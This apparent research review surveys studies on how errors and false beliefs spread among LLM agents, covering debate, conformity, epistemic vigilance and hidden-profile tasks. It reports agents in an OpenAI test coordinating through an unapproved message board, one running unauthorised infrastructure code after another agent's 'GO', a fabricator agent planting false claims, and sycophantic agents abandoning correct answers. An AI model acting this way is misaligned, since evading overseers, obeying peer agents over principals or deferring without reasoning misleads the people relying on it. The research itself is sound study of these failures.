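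A designer who relied on the formula would overestimate how much a fourth identical check helps. It would be better to check the numbers once, right after the researcher extracts them, and then use a different kind of check later. For example, a second agent could open the filing and recompute the growth rate without seeing the analyst's answer. This agent would also make mistakes, but they would be less likely to coincide with the first program's.

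### When later agents repair an error

Errors can also shrink as agents rewrite each other's work. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three agents write on ten topics, such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They ran 500 chains without planting any errors. They split each answer into single claims and used a set of reference facts and a judge model to score each claim from 0 (supported) to 1 (unsupported).

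In chains of three agents, the average error score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The next table shows what happened to individual claims. Weakened claims are those that moved closer to the facts without becoming correct, as when "photosynthesis takes place in every plant cell" became "in most plant cells".

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
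|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Error kept | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Error made worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed in meaning | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Agents corrected or weakened more than half of the claims and made an error worse in only 7.3% of cases overall. But they also removed or damaged some true statements, and the accuracy of the answers fell from 0.789 to 0.769. A low error score can therefore mean that an agent wrote less or more vaguely, rather than more accurately.

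The fall in the error score is also partly due to the order in which the models wrote. GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the average for first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B's is identical to the average for third agents, which implies that in the main runs GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. If LLaMA simply makes fewer unsupported claims, the score would have fallen even if no agent had corrected anything.

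Another comparison in the same paper suggests some of the improvement is real. Jamshidi and colleagues tried all six orders of the three models. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it wrote first. Its accuracy stayed at about 0.79, so the loss of accuracy in the main runs may be due more to LLaMA than to rewriting. A single model that revised its own answer also improved, from 0.417 to 0.371, so part of the benefit doesn't require a second agent.

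The later agents in the two studies had very different information, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of the one from the financial pipeline. In the study by Jamshidi and colleagues, later agents received the original question and everything that earlier agents had written, and they could also draw on what they had learned about photosynthesis in training. An analyst that receives a wrong figure for Boeing's costs may have seen the correct one in training, but it was told to use only the researcher's output. If this explanation is right, agents should correct errors about general facts much more often than errors about facts that only one of them has looked up, such as the contents of a file or the result of a test. Most reports from subagents contain facts that only the subagent has looked up.

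The explanation still needs a direct test. Jamshidi and colleagues list planted errors and chains of five and seven agents among their methods, but they publish no results for either. A test could plant equal numbers of general errors and errors in looked-up facts in one pipeline, and vary whether the later agents can open the source.

### Error amplification in different arrangements

A widely quoted set of figures compares how errors grow when agents work in arrangements other than a line. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The last column of the table is calculated from the success rates.

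| Arrangement | Error amplification | Success rate | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Separate agents whose outputs are joined together | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Peers that debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Orchestrator with subagents that also message each other | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The second column shows error amplification, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the text in the agents' records as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The figure of 17 for separate agents can't mean that they fail 17 times as often as the single agent, which already failed at 53% of its tasks. Even a team that failed at every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. Kim and colleagues also define a plain ratio of failure rates, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3 for teams.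 Once they had accounted for other features of the arrangements, error amplification did not significantly predict success ($p = 0.658$).

The figure of 17.2 is also weak evidence about how errors pass between agents, because the agents in that arrangement never read each other's work. A program joined their outputs. Their errors reached the final answer because nothing removed them, without any agent having to believe another.

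The paper also counts errors by type. Agents contradicted themselves in 12.3–18.7% of single-agent cases, depending on the task, compared with 9.1% with an orchestrator and 11.5% with debating peers. They forgot or ignored an established fact in 15.8–25.2% of single-agent cases, 8.3% with an orchestrator and 11.2% with peers. Calculation errors that had built up over several steps fell less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3% in both arrangements. They rose to 26.4% when subagents could message each other as well as the orchestrator, which Kim and colleagues attribute to rounding errors that spread. An orchestrator that reads several reports can see that two of them disagree, but it cannot tell from a rounded number that anything is wrong. The planted dollar amounts in the financial pipeline were hard to spot for much the same reason.

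An orchestrator can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) modelled false statements in agent teams the way epidemiologists model an infection. In that model, an error spreads if agents pick it up from their neighbours faster than they drop it. Errors quickly reached nearly every agent in teams with a central hub or very dense connections, and built up more slowly where communication was decentralised. This seems to conflict with the low amplification that Kim and colleagues found for orchestrators. A likely reason is that their orchestrators compared the subagents' reports before combining them. A hub can keep a false report from reaching the other agents or send it to all of them, and a diagram of who talks to whom doesn't show which it will do.

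### False beliefs in groups with memory

A pipeline ends when it delivers its report, but agents that keep memories or share a searchable store can encounter the same false statement repeatedly. In November 2026, press reports described a "Mandela effect" among agents, named after many people's false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. The reports were based on *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

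Each trial had six agents. One, the fabricator, had instructions to promote a false claim, and the other five had to judge whether it was true. In each of ten rounds, the agents searched a simulated web, read messages from their neighbours, and accepted the claim, rejected it or declared themselves uncertain. Each then summarised what it had learned in a private memory. Agents that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find in the next round. The 540 claims ranged from highly plausible to impossible, and all were false statements that something belonged to a category, such as a company's products.

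When the researchers asked ten models about the claims directly, the models accepted between 0.0% and 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, the five agents accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. Qwen3-32B rose from 0.0% to an average of 94.5%, GPT-5.5 from 2.6% to 50.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.2% to 35.1%.

These numbers overstate how gullible the agents were. The agents had never heard of the invented things, so their low initial acceptance rates reflect unfamiliarity more than resistance. An agent that then finds several articles about a new product, and none that contradict them, has some reason to believe the product exists. All 540 claims were false, so the study can't show whether the agents would have accepted true news more readily. The four Qwen models had less excuse for accepting an average of 82.4% of the impossible claims, because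 their own knowledge should have ruled those out.

The agents also had less evidence than it seemed. Three supporting articles might come from the fabricator and two agents that had believed it, yet a reader could easily count them as three independent sources. But acceptance stayed high even when the five agents never published anything, so the fabricator's own messages and articles were enough. Changing who could message whom made little difference to the final acceptance rate for most models, perhaps because every agent could search the same web.

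Yu and colleagues then silenced the fabricator halfway through experiments with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but left its articles online and the other agents' memories intact. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. Removing the source of an error therefore does not undo the error once other agents have stored it. The same would presumably apply if an honest agent corrected its own mistake without telling the agents that had already used it.

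Corrections worked better the more specific they were and the more agents they reached. With Qwen3-8B, 84.4% of the agents accepted the claims when nobody intervened. A general reminder to think independently and weigh the evidence lowered this to 79.7%, and labelling the original web pages as official lowered it to 83.4%. Articles that refuted the claims lowered it to 57.1%, and a correction sent to every agent lowered it to 27.8%. The last two interventions require someone who already knows that the claims are false, just as the checks in the financial pipeline required reference values.

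Memory doesn't always preserve an error, though. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models a set of multiple-choice questions, then exposed each model to a group of agents that all argued for the same wrong answer. Each model answered again either immediately or, in a separate condition, using only its own summary of the discussion, which served as a message to its later self. When the group's members had no special roles, 12 of the 13 models gave up fewer correct answers after summarising than when they answered immediately. The share of correct answers given up fell from 27.4% to 3.0% for GPT-5 and from 15.5% to 11.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet, but rose from 61.7% to 85.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

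Xu and colleagues used questions that the models had often answered correctly on their own, so a model could use what it already knew once the group was gone. The agents in Yu and colleagues' study had no earlier knowledge of the invented things, and they kept seeing the same articles.

False beliefs also spread among agents outside such experiments, without anyone planting them. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test found a way to communicate through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode for the evaluation organisation METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Many of the agents believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. They had taken this from the research paper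 that describes the test, a reasonable source, but as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never implemented that check. About ten hours after the board began, the agent that had started it told a newcomer that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", the agents' term for the supposed rule. The newcomer became one of the board's main coordinators and handed out hundreds of assignments, many of which made sense only if the rule existed. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. For more than a day, most of the activity on the board went into problems that the supposed rule had created.

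## Why debating agents give up correct answers

Agents in a debate often abandon a correct answer and adopt another agent's mistake. Each agent works out its own answer before reading the others', so one with the right answer should be able to point out the mistake. The agents on OpenAI's unapproved message board, by contrast, had no easy way to check the supposed rule.

### How a debate works

Once the agents have answered alone, each one receives the question again in every later round, along with its own last answer and those of the others, and writes an updated answer. After two or three rounds, a program takes a majority vote. In the notation that Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) use in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, the answer of agent $i$ in round $t$ is

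$$g_i^t \sim l_i\big(P(q,\; o_i^t,\; g_i^{t-1})\big)$$

where $l_i$ is the agent's model, $P$ the prompt, $q$ the question and $o_i^t$ the other agents' answers from the previous round. The question never changes, so an agent can improve only by learning from the other answers or by thinking again.

The procedure comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They had three copies of an early ChatGPT model debate for two rounds. Accuracy on arithmetic was 67.0% for a single agent, 69.0% for a vote among three agents that didn't debate, and 81.8% for debate. On school maths problems, it was 77% for one agent, 81% for the vote and 85% for debate, and the advantage of debate over voting was within the margin of error. Debate also beat a single agent on multiple-choice knowledge questions, 71.1% to 63.9%, but the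 researchers did not test a vote on those questions.

Du and colleagues described the models in their debates as "agreeable" and found that prompts which made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. In one of their examples, two agents had to count the gems in a treasure chest. The first answered 225 and the second gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the second agent's solution, the first changed its answer to 560, and a round later it said it agreed with the second agent. In other debates, all the agents started out wrong and still reached the right answer, but some debates converged on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed.

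### Voting against debating

Later researchers asked how much of the improvement comes from having several answers rather than from debating them. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with a plain vote on seven benchmarks, using five agents. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a plain vote 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

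For Qwen, the whole gap between voting and the best debate comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both scored about 73%. Longer debates did worse on arithmetic. After three rounds the team got 67% right, below the 81% of an average single agent, so debate seems to have done harm here.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that debate alone does not raise expected accuracy. In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight and picks an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it adds 1 to the weight of an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself. Let $A$ be the sum of an agent's weights, $p$ its chance of picking the correct answer, and $n$ the number of answers it reads. If the agents it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is, they supply $np$ correct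 answers on average, and its expected chance of being right in the next round is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{Ap + np}{A + n} = p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A single debate can raise or lower the agents' chance of being right, but on average they are no more likely to be right after debating than before.

Suppose three agents choose between two answers, and each starts with a weight of 3 on the correct one and 2 on the wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. If they vote without debating, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The table shows the effect of one round of debate.

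| Correct answers before the debate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often this happens | 6.4% | 28.8% | 43.2% | 21.6% |
| Each agent's chance of being right afterwards | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Chance that a new vote is right | 31.6% | 50% | 68.4% | 84.4% |

Averaged over the four cases, an agent's chance of being right is still 60%, and the vote is right 64.2% of the time, slightly less than without the debate. A vote helps most when the agents make different mistakes, but the debate has pushed all three in the same direction.

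The conclusion depends on the model's assumption that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them. If correct answers came with more convincing arguments, they would add more than 1 to the weights and expected accuracy would rise. The theorem doesn't rule this out. But Choi and colleagues found that their agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, which suggests that the arguments made little difference in those tests.

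The agents in the model also treat each round's answers as new evidence. A careful reasoner would give less weight to answers after the first round, because they already reflect the first-round answers. The theorem also assumes that an agent's colleagues are on average as accurate as the agent itself, which is true at the start for copies of one language model. In a mixed group, a strong agent would lose accuracy and a weak one would gain it.

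### Which answers change

Wynn and colleagues tested ten mixed groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, and compared each group's vote before the debate with its vote after two rounds. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. On general knowledge, it fell in seven groups, including one with a Llama agent and two Mistral agents that dropped from 40.0% to 28.0%. On school maths, it rose in six groups. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, but the common-sense results all point the same way.

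Overall, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it.

Wynn and colleagues then changed the prompt to encourage correct answers. The new prompt told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that it should maximise its total. The researchers did no training, so the payoff existed only in the prompt. The change did not significantly reduce the loss of correct answers and in many cases increased it. This result would make sense if agents treat agreement as a sign of truth, because joining the majority would then maximise their expected payoff. It would be surprising if they gave in only to please each other.

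In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with others at the expense of accuracy, in debates between agents running on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. They looked at whether agents give reasons when they change sides. When two agents disagreed on a common-sense question and one of them was right, they ended up agreeing on the right answer less than 20% of the time.

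The researchers measured how often an agent gave up a correct answer during a disagreement. They also had GPT-5-mini rate each agent's sycophancy from 0 to 100, based on how far it echoed the others instead of reasoning independently. Across the common-sense debates, the two measures correlated at 0.902. This can't establish that sycophancy causes the losses, because the measures partly overlap: the rating prompt lists changing a response to match others without independent reasoning as a sign of sycophancy. The correlation does suggest that where agents lost the most correct answers, they offered little reasoning of their own for the switch.

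Telling agents to be more or less agreeable had a modest effect on accuracy. Yao and colleagues tried 45 combinations of instructions for two Qwen agents, and accuracy ranged from 81.98% to 83.87%. It was lowest when both agents were told to keep the peace.

Agents also change their answers when they aren't shown any disagreement. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), Hao, Wu and colleagues had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 questions, and studied the roughly 1,000 on which the agents disagreed. Asking an agent to reconsider, without showing it any other answers, changed 37% of its answers. Agents replaced 29.3% of the remaining answers with another agent's answer when they saw what the others had chosen. Those 960 changes corrected 349 answers and made 295 correct answers wrong, and the other 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Wynn and colleagues had no condition in which agents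 reconsidered without seeing their peers' answers, so some of the losses they observed might have occurred anyway.

### The peers or the prompt

An agent in a debate reads a longer prompt than an agent working alone, and the extra text could disrupt its reasoning whatever it contains. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated this effect from the effect of the colleagues' arguments. They ran teams of ten identical agents for three rounds under three conditions: agents read their colleagues' reasoning about the same problem, read reasoning about unrelated problems, or saw only their own previous answer and reconsidered it. Every condition ended with a vote.

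| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Hard maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Hard maths, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Hard knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Hard knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |
| Hard knowledge questions, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

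Debate was never the best condition, and it used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as reconsidering alone. For Qwen on hard maths, unrelated reasoning did no harm, so the loss came from what the other agents had written about the problem. For Ministral on the same test, both unrelated reasoning and the other agents' reasoning did great harm. Part of this harm is probably an artefact of the 350-token limit on replies. On the knowledge questions, that limit cut off most of Ministral's replies before they reached a usable answer, until the researchers raised it.

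Debate also made the teams look more certain. On the knowledge questions, 90.1% of the Qwen agents in a team agreed on an answer after debating, compared with 81.7% after reconsidering alone, but the debating teams were right less often. An orchestrator that used agreement to measure accuracy would therefore rate the less accurate teams higher.

Bertalanič and Fortuna find it notable that Qwen's teams lost accuracy although the individual agents were more likely to correct a wrong answer (18.9%) than to give up a right one (12.9%). They blame the vote. But the two percentages have different bases, since a team whose agents are mostly right has more correct answers to lose. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, an agent gives up correct ones at rate $v$ and corrects wrong ones at rate $r$, the team loses more than it gains when

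$$pv > (1-p)r$$

At Qwen's rates, this happens once about 59% of the answers are correct, and these teams were close to that level. Exchanging answers may therefore have helped little or not at all, even before the vote.

The models in this study are small, and none are frontier models or trained to reason at length. Conformity was even higher in a preliminary test with the larger Qwen2.5-32B. But Hao and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4o. A vote after a full debate and a vote after each agent had reconsidered alone were both right 77.35% of the time, and the debate used 57% more tokens. After debating, the group correctly answered 107 questions it had got wrong when agents reconsidered alone, but it missed another 107 it had got right.

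### Endorsements that nobody checked

Grice's maxim of quality helps explain why a sensible agent might give up a correct answer. If a colleague writes "I agree, the answer is 595", a cooperative reader assumes that the colleague has grounds for it, such as having done the sum. When the first agent in the treasure chest debate finally endorsed 595, its message contained no new calculation. If the agent had not checked the answer, its endorsement broke the maxim even though 595 was correct, and the next reader would count two agents in favour of 595 when only one had worked it out.

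Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and each of three agents, working alone, is right 60% of the time. One agent answers A and sees that the other two answered B. If those two worked independently, the chance that B is right is 60%, and the agent should switch. If one of them copied the other, their two answers count as only one, the agent's own answer cancels it out, and the chance is 50%. The messages look the same in both cases. An agent that assumes the others followed the maxim will switch in the second case too, and its endorsement of B will then mislead whoever reads it next.

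Models give up correct answers more often when more of their peers endorse the same wrong one. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 open-weight models that other models had given a wrong answer. The models abandoned 11.2% of their correct answers to general knowledge questions when one peer gave the wrong answer, and 22.8% when four peers did. On questions about obscure facts, which a model can't work out for itself, they abandoned 71.0% when four peers were wrong. They abandoned fewer correct answers if a single peer gave the right one. Adding a one-line reason made the wrong answer slightly more persuasive, while stating it with great certainty made it less persuasive. The peers' answers were scripted, and were unanimous except in tests that included a dissenter, so these rates don't show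 how often real debates go wrong.

An agent may also endorse an answer that conflicts with its own reasoning. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Scripted colleagues then insisted on a wrong answer, such as Rome. Ni and Zou used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words to look for the unstated country, Spain, at the moment the model gave in. They found clear traces of the original country in three of four models, and in all four when they hid the model's earlier answer. They claim only that the model still represented the premise behind its first answer, not that it still believed the answer. Even so, agents can agree more in their answers than in their reasoning.

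### When debate helps

Hussain and Nielbo found that making agents more stubborn also makes them worse at accepting corrections. On general knowledge questions, the strongest published remedy made models 7.9 points more likely to keep a correct answer when the other agents were wrong, but 15.3 points less likely to accept a correct answer when the others were right.

The exception was having models work through the question step by step before committing to an answer. In subjects where they could reliably derive the answer, such as parts of mathematics, this raised both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points. On hard science questions and obscure facts, it raised one rate but lowered the other. Debate is therefore most promising when agents check each other's answers by redoing a calculation or running a program. This fits the results of Wynn and colleagues, whose groups improved most often on school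 maths.

The outcome of a debate also depends on whether any agent starts with the right answer. In the study by Hao and colleagues, about half of the agents that were wrong and stayed wrong after reconsidering alone had no colleague with the correct answer. In a separate test, the researchers controlled how many of an agent's four colleagues were right. Accuracy was 5.6% with none, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A lone correct colleague rarely prevailed, so agents need to do more than exchange answers if a debate is to rescue a minority opinion.

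Groups of different models can have knowledge that copies of one model lack, but their scores should be compared with that of their best member. In Wynn and colleagues' tests, debating improved the score of a group with one agent of each model from 86.8% to 90.2% on school maths, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.2%.

Choi and colleagues tried to steer debates toward correct answers. When they prevented agents from changing correct answers, Qwen's average score rose to 82–84%, but this method requires knowing which answers are correct. They also tested two practical rules: agents either kept an answer if it matched the majority's or sometimes adopted the majority's answer. Debates under these rules scored 74–76%, better than ordinary debate but still slightly below a plain vote without debate.

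In all of these tests, every agent received the same question and information. Debate can help more when agents hold different facts, because voting can't combine those facts. Agents could also state their confidence in each answer so that other agents could weigh it accordingly, but this helps only if the stated confidence is accurate.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents that divide up a project face a similar problem, since each may assume that another has checked the result. Psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility for the same effect among bystanders, who fail to help because others are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether it happens in teams of Claude agents. A project manager split a programming task among eight coders, and the researchers compared the team's result with that of a single agent running on the same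 model.

In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running on Claude Mythos Preview than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five or less for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task, or when working alone, are therefore weak evidence of how a team of its copies will behave.

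Another model read the records and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged over the models. The last column shows how much of that advantage remains after accounting for the three behaviours.

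| Arrangement | Gain, in percentage points | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This is a statistical association, and it was much weaker for the recommender, where it held consistently only for Opus 4.7. The benchmark is also open to question, because a team that treats fewer patients saves money, and the researchers take the single agent's choice as the target.

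This can happen even when everything the coders write is true. A coder can truthfully report that its module is finished, and a manager that reads eight such reports may infer that the whole program is safe, though no coder claimed this. A coder that notices missed cases outside its own module and doesn't mention them gives the manager too little information, which breaks the maxim of quantity. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that freely edits other agents' work can also cause harm.

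Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system, and neither did the group chat. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a document that set out the safety requirements for the whole system and made one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. This brought teams up to the level of single agents on the sepsis task and came close on the recommender, except with Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind.

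The document seems to have worked by making the coders more cautious, since it did not lead to more testing. The safety lead made it more likely that someone tested the program and fixed what was wrong. The lead had a duty to check the whole system and the power to repair it, so the study doesn't show which mattered more. A further test could use a lead that can report problems but can't edit the other coders' files.

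## When an agent should believe another agent

A manager that receives reports from eight coders can't redo all eight modules without defeating the purpose of dividing the work, so it has to take most of what it reads on trust. Assuming that other agents are cooperative keeps messages short and quick to use, but it also means the reader can be misled when a colleague is wrong or lying. People have the same problem in conversation, and they mostly get by without believing everything or checking everything.

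### Understanding a message without believing it

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation from others. In their account, a remark can set off two processes at once, one that works out what the speaker means and one that assesses whether to believe it. To interpret the remark, the hearer tentatively trusts the speaker and looks for a meaning that would be worth hearing if it were true, but the hearer need not accept that meaning. An orchestrator can therefore take "Some of the tests passed" to imply that some failed, as Grice would expect, and still doubt that the writer ran any tests.

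Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street. People trust strangers not to bump into them, but they still pay some attention to where everyone is heading, and more when someone looks distracted or aggressive. This vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, and it makes ordinary trust safe.

An agent can be vigilant about the source of a claim or about its content. A reliable source is competent, meaning it has true information, and benevolent, meaning it intends to share that information. Both depend on the topic and the situation. You might trust a friend about Japanese prints, but less when she is selling one. Competence is usually the main concern among subagents of a single orchestrator, while benevolence matters more when an agent deals with another company's agent.

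A hearer checks the content of a message by comparing it with what they already believe. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Since it takes many years to become a doctor, either Lucy is wrong or Gil isn't one, and you give up whichever belief you hold less firmly. The check takes little effort because understanding the remark has already brought the relevant beliefs to mind. But an agent that receives a figure from a file it has never seen may have no relevant beliefs to compare it with.

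Language models seem largely able to check content but often fail to do so. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes more than a million trials with six models. The models reliably detected fabricated statistics, such as an impossibly narrow confidence interval, when shown them in isolation. But when they had to combine several sources, they treated the same kind of statistics as valid, and sometimes endorsed a source after noting in their reasoning that its numbers were fabricated.

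An agent should also be vigilant about instructions, since a request usually implies that the speaker has the authority to make it. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, quote an example from OpenAI's unapproved message board. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent reasoned "Wow crucial: the GO authorization arrived!" and ran the unauthorised code, although the second agent had no authority to approve it.

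### Four scouts, one of which lies

Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice an unreliable source without being warned. In each episode, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on four scripted scouts, who each reported part of the truth, with some overlap. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision.

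A listener can identify the liar because the reports overlap. Suppose three scouts report the speed of traffic on the north road. Two report 60 km/h and the third reports 20. A listener that averages the reports gets about 47 km/h and takes another road where traffic moves at 50. A listener that rejects the third report takes the north road, which is faster. If it also remembers who sent the false report, it can be careful when that scout later describes a road no other scout has seen.

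Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, as the first listener does. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. As the lying scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models closed more of the gap between the trusting policy and one given the liar's identity. The models' ranking was the same in four scenarios.

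The overall accuracy doesn't show whether Mythos 5 learned to distrust a particular scout or just compared the reports afresh each time. Testing it on decisions where only the liar had information would show which it did. The experiment also favoured trusting the majority, because the liar was always the odd one out. If two scouts make the same mistake, "Learn who lies" excludes the honest one that contradicts them. This is a serious risk among copies of one model, which tend to do the same things. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a programming project, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name.

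### A choice that needs everyone's facts

Sometimes an agent should believe the one agent that disagrees with all the others. In a hidden-profile task, the facts that every member knows favour a wrong option, and facts each known to only one member reveal the right one. The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced these tasks in 1985 to study how groups of people pool information.

Suppose four agents have to choose a hosting provider, North or South, and each fact in the table is an equally important advantage.

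| Advantage | Provider | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower price | North | All four agents |
| Faster support | North | All four agents |
| Easier migration | North | All four agents |
| More storage | South | All four agents |
| No outages last year | South | Agent 1 |
| Encrypted backups | South | Agent 2 |
| A data centre in the required country | South | Agent 3 |
| A licence that covers the client's software | South | Agent 4 |

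Each of the four agents knows three advantages of North and two of South, so if they vote without discussion, they all choose North. That is the wrong choice, because the full set of facts gives South five advantages and North three. If only agent 1 shares its fact, the other three see a tie and agent 1 still prefers North. Three agents have to share their facts before all four prefer South.

Each agent also has a plausible reason to keep quiet. Everyone seems to agree on North, so another point in favour of South looks irrelevant, and leaving it out can seem to follow the maxims of relation and quantity. The other agents assume that a colleague would have mentioned anything important, so they take the silence to mean that South has no further advantages.

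In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents chose between two options in areas such as hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 episodes for each model. A majority of the group picked the right option about 85% of the time with Mythos 5 but only 17–36% of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. The other models' groups did worse than the 50% expected from guessing because the discussion left them with the misleading evidence they had started with. Anthropic concludes that performance rises with model intelligence, but that conclusion rests heavily on Mythos 5 because the other models were so far behind.

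### HiddenBench and the missing facts

The largest set of these tasks is HiddenBench, from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026). Of its 65 tasks, five come from experiments with people, three are new and written by hand, and GPT-4.1 generated the other 57. The researchers kept a generated task only if, before any discussion, GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. Across 15 models, agents chose the right option 30.1% of the time after discussing a task, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, at 67.1%. Larger models and models that reasoned better individually did not reliably do better in groups.

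In one task, village leaders have to decide where to evacuate. One agent knows that the river is nearly as high as the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, so one agent has to mention its fact before knowing why it matters.

Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 24 groups of four people, who had 15 minutes to chat and earned money for correct answers.

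| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. People were worse at solving the problem but better at getting the facts from each other. GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, so the comparison may no longer hold.

A group can fail at this either because its members don't share their facts or because they don't use the facts they hear. Li and colleagues distinguished these two causes on 18 tasks.

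| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarises what the others have disclosed | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two facts and a doubt about the leading option | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's first message contains all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

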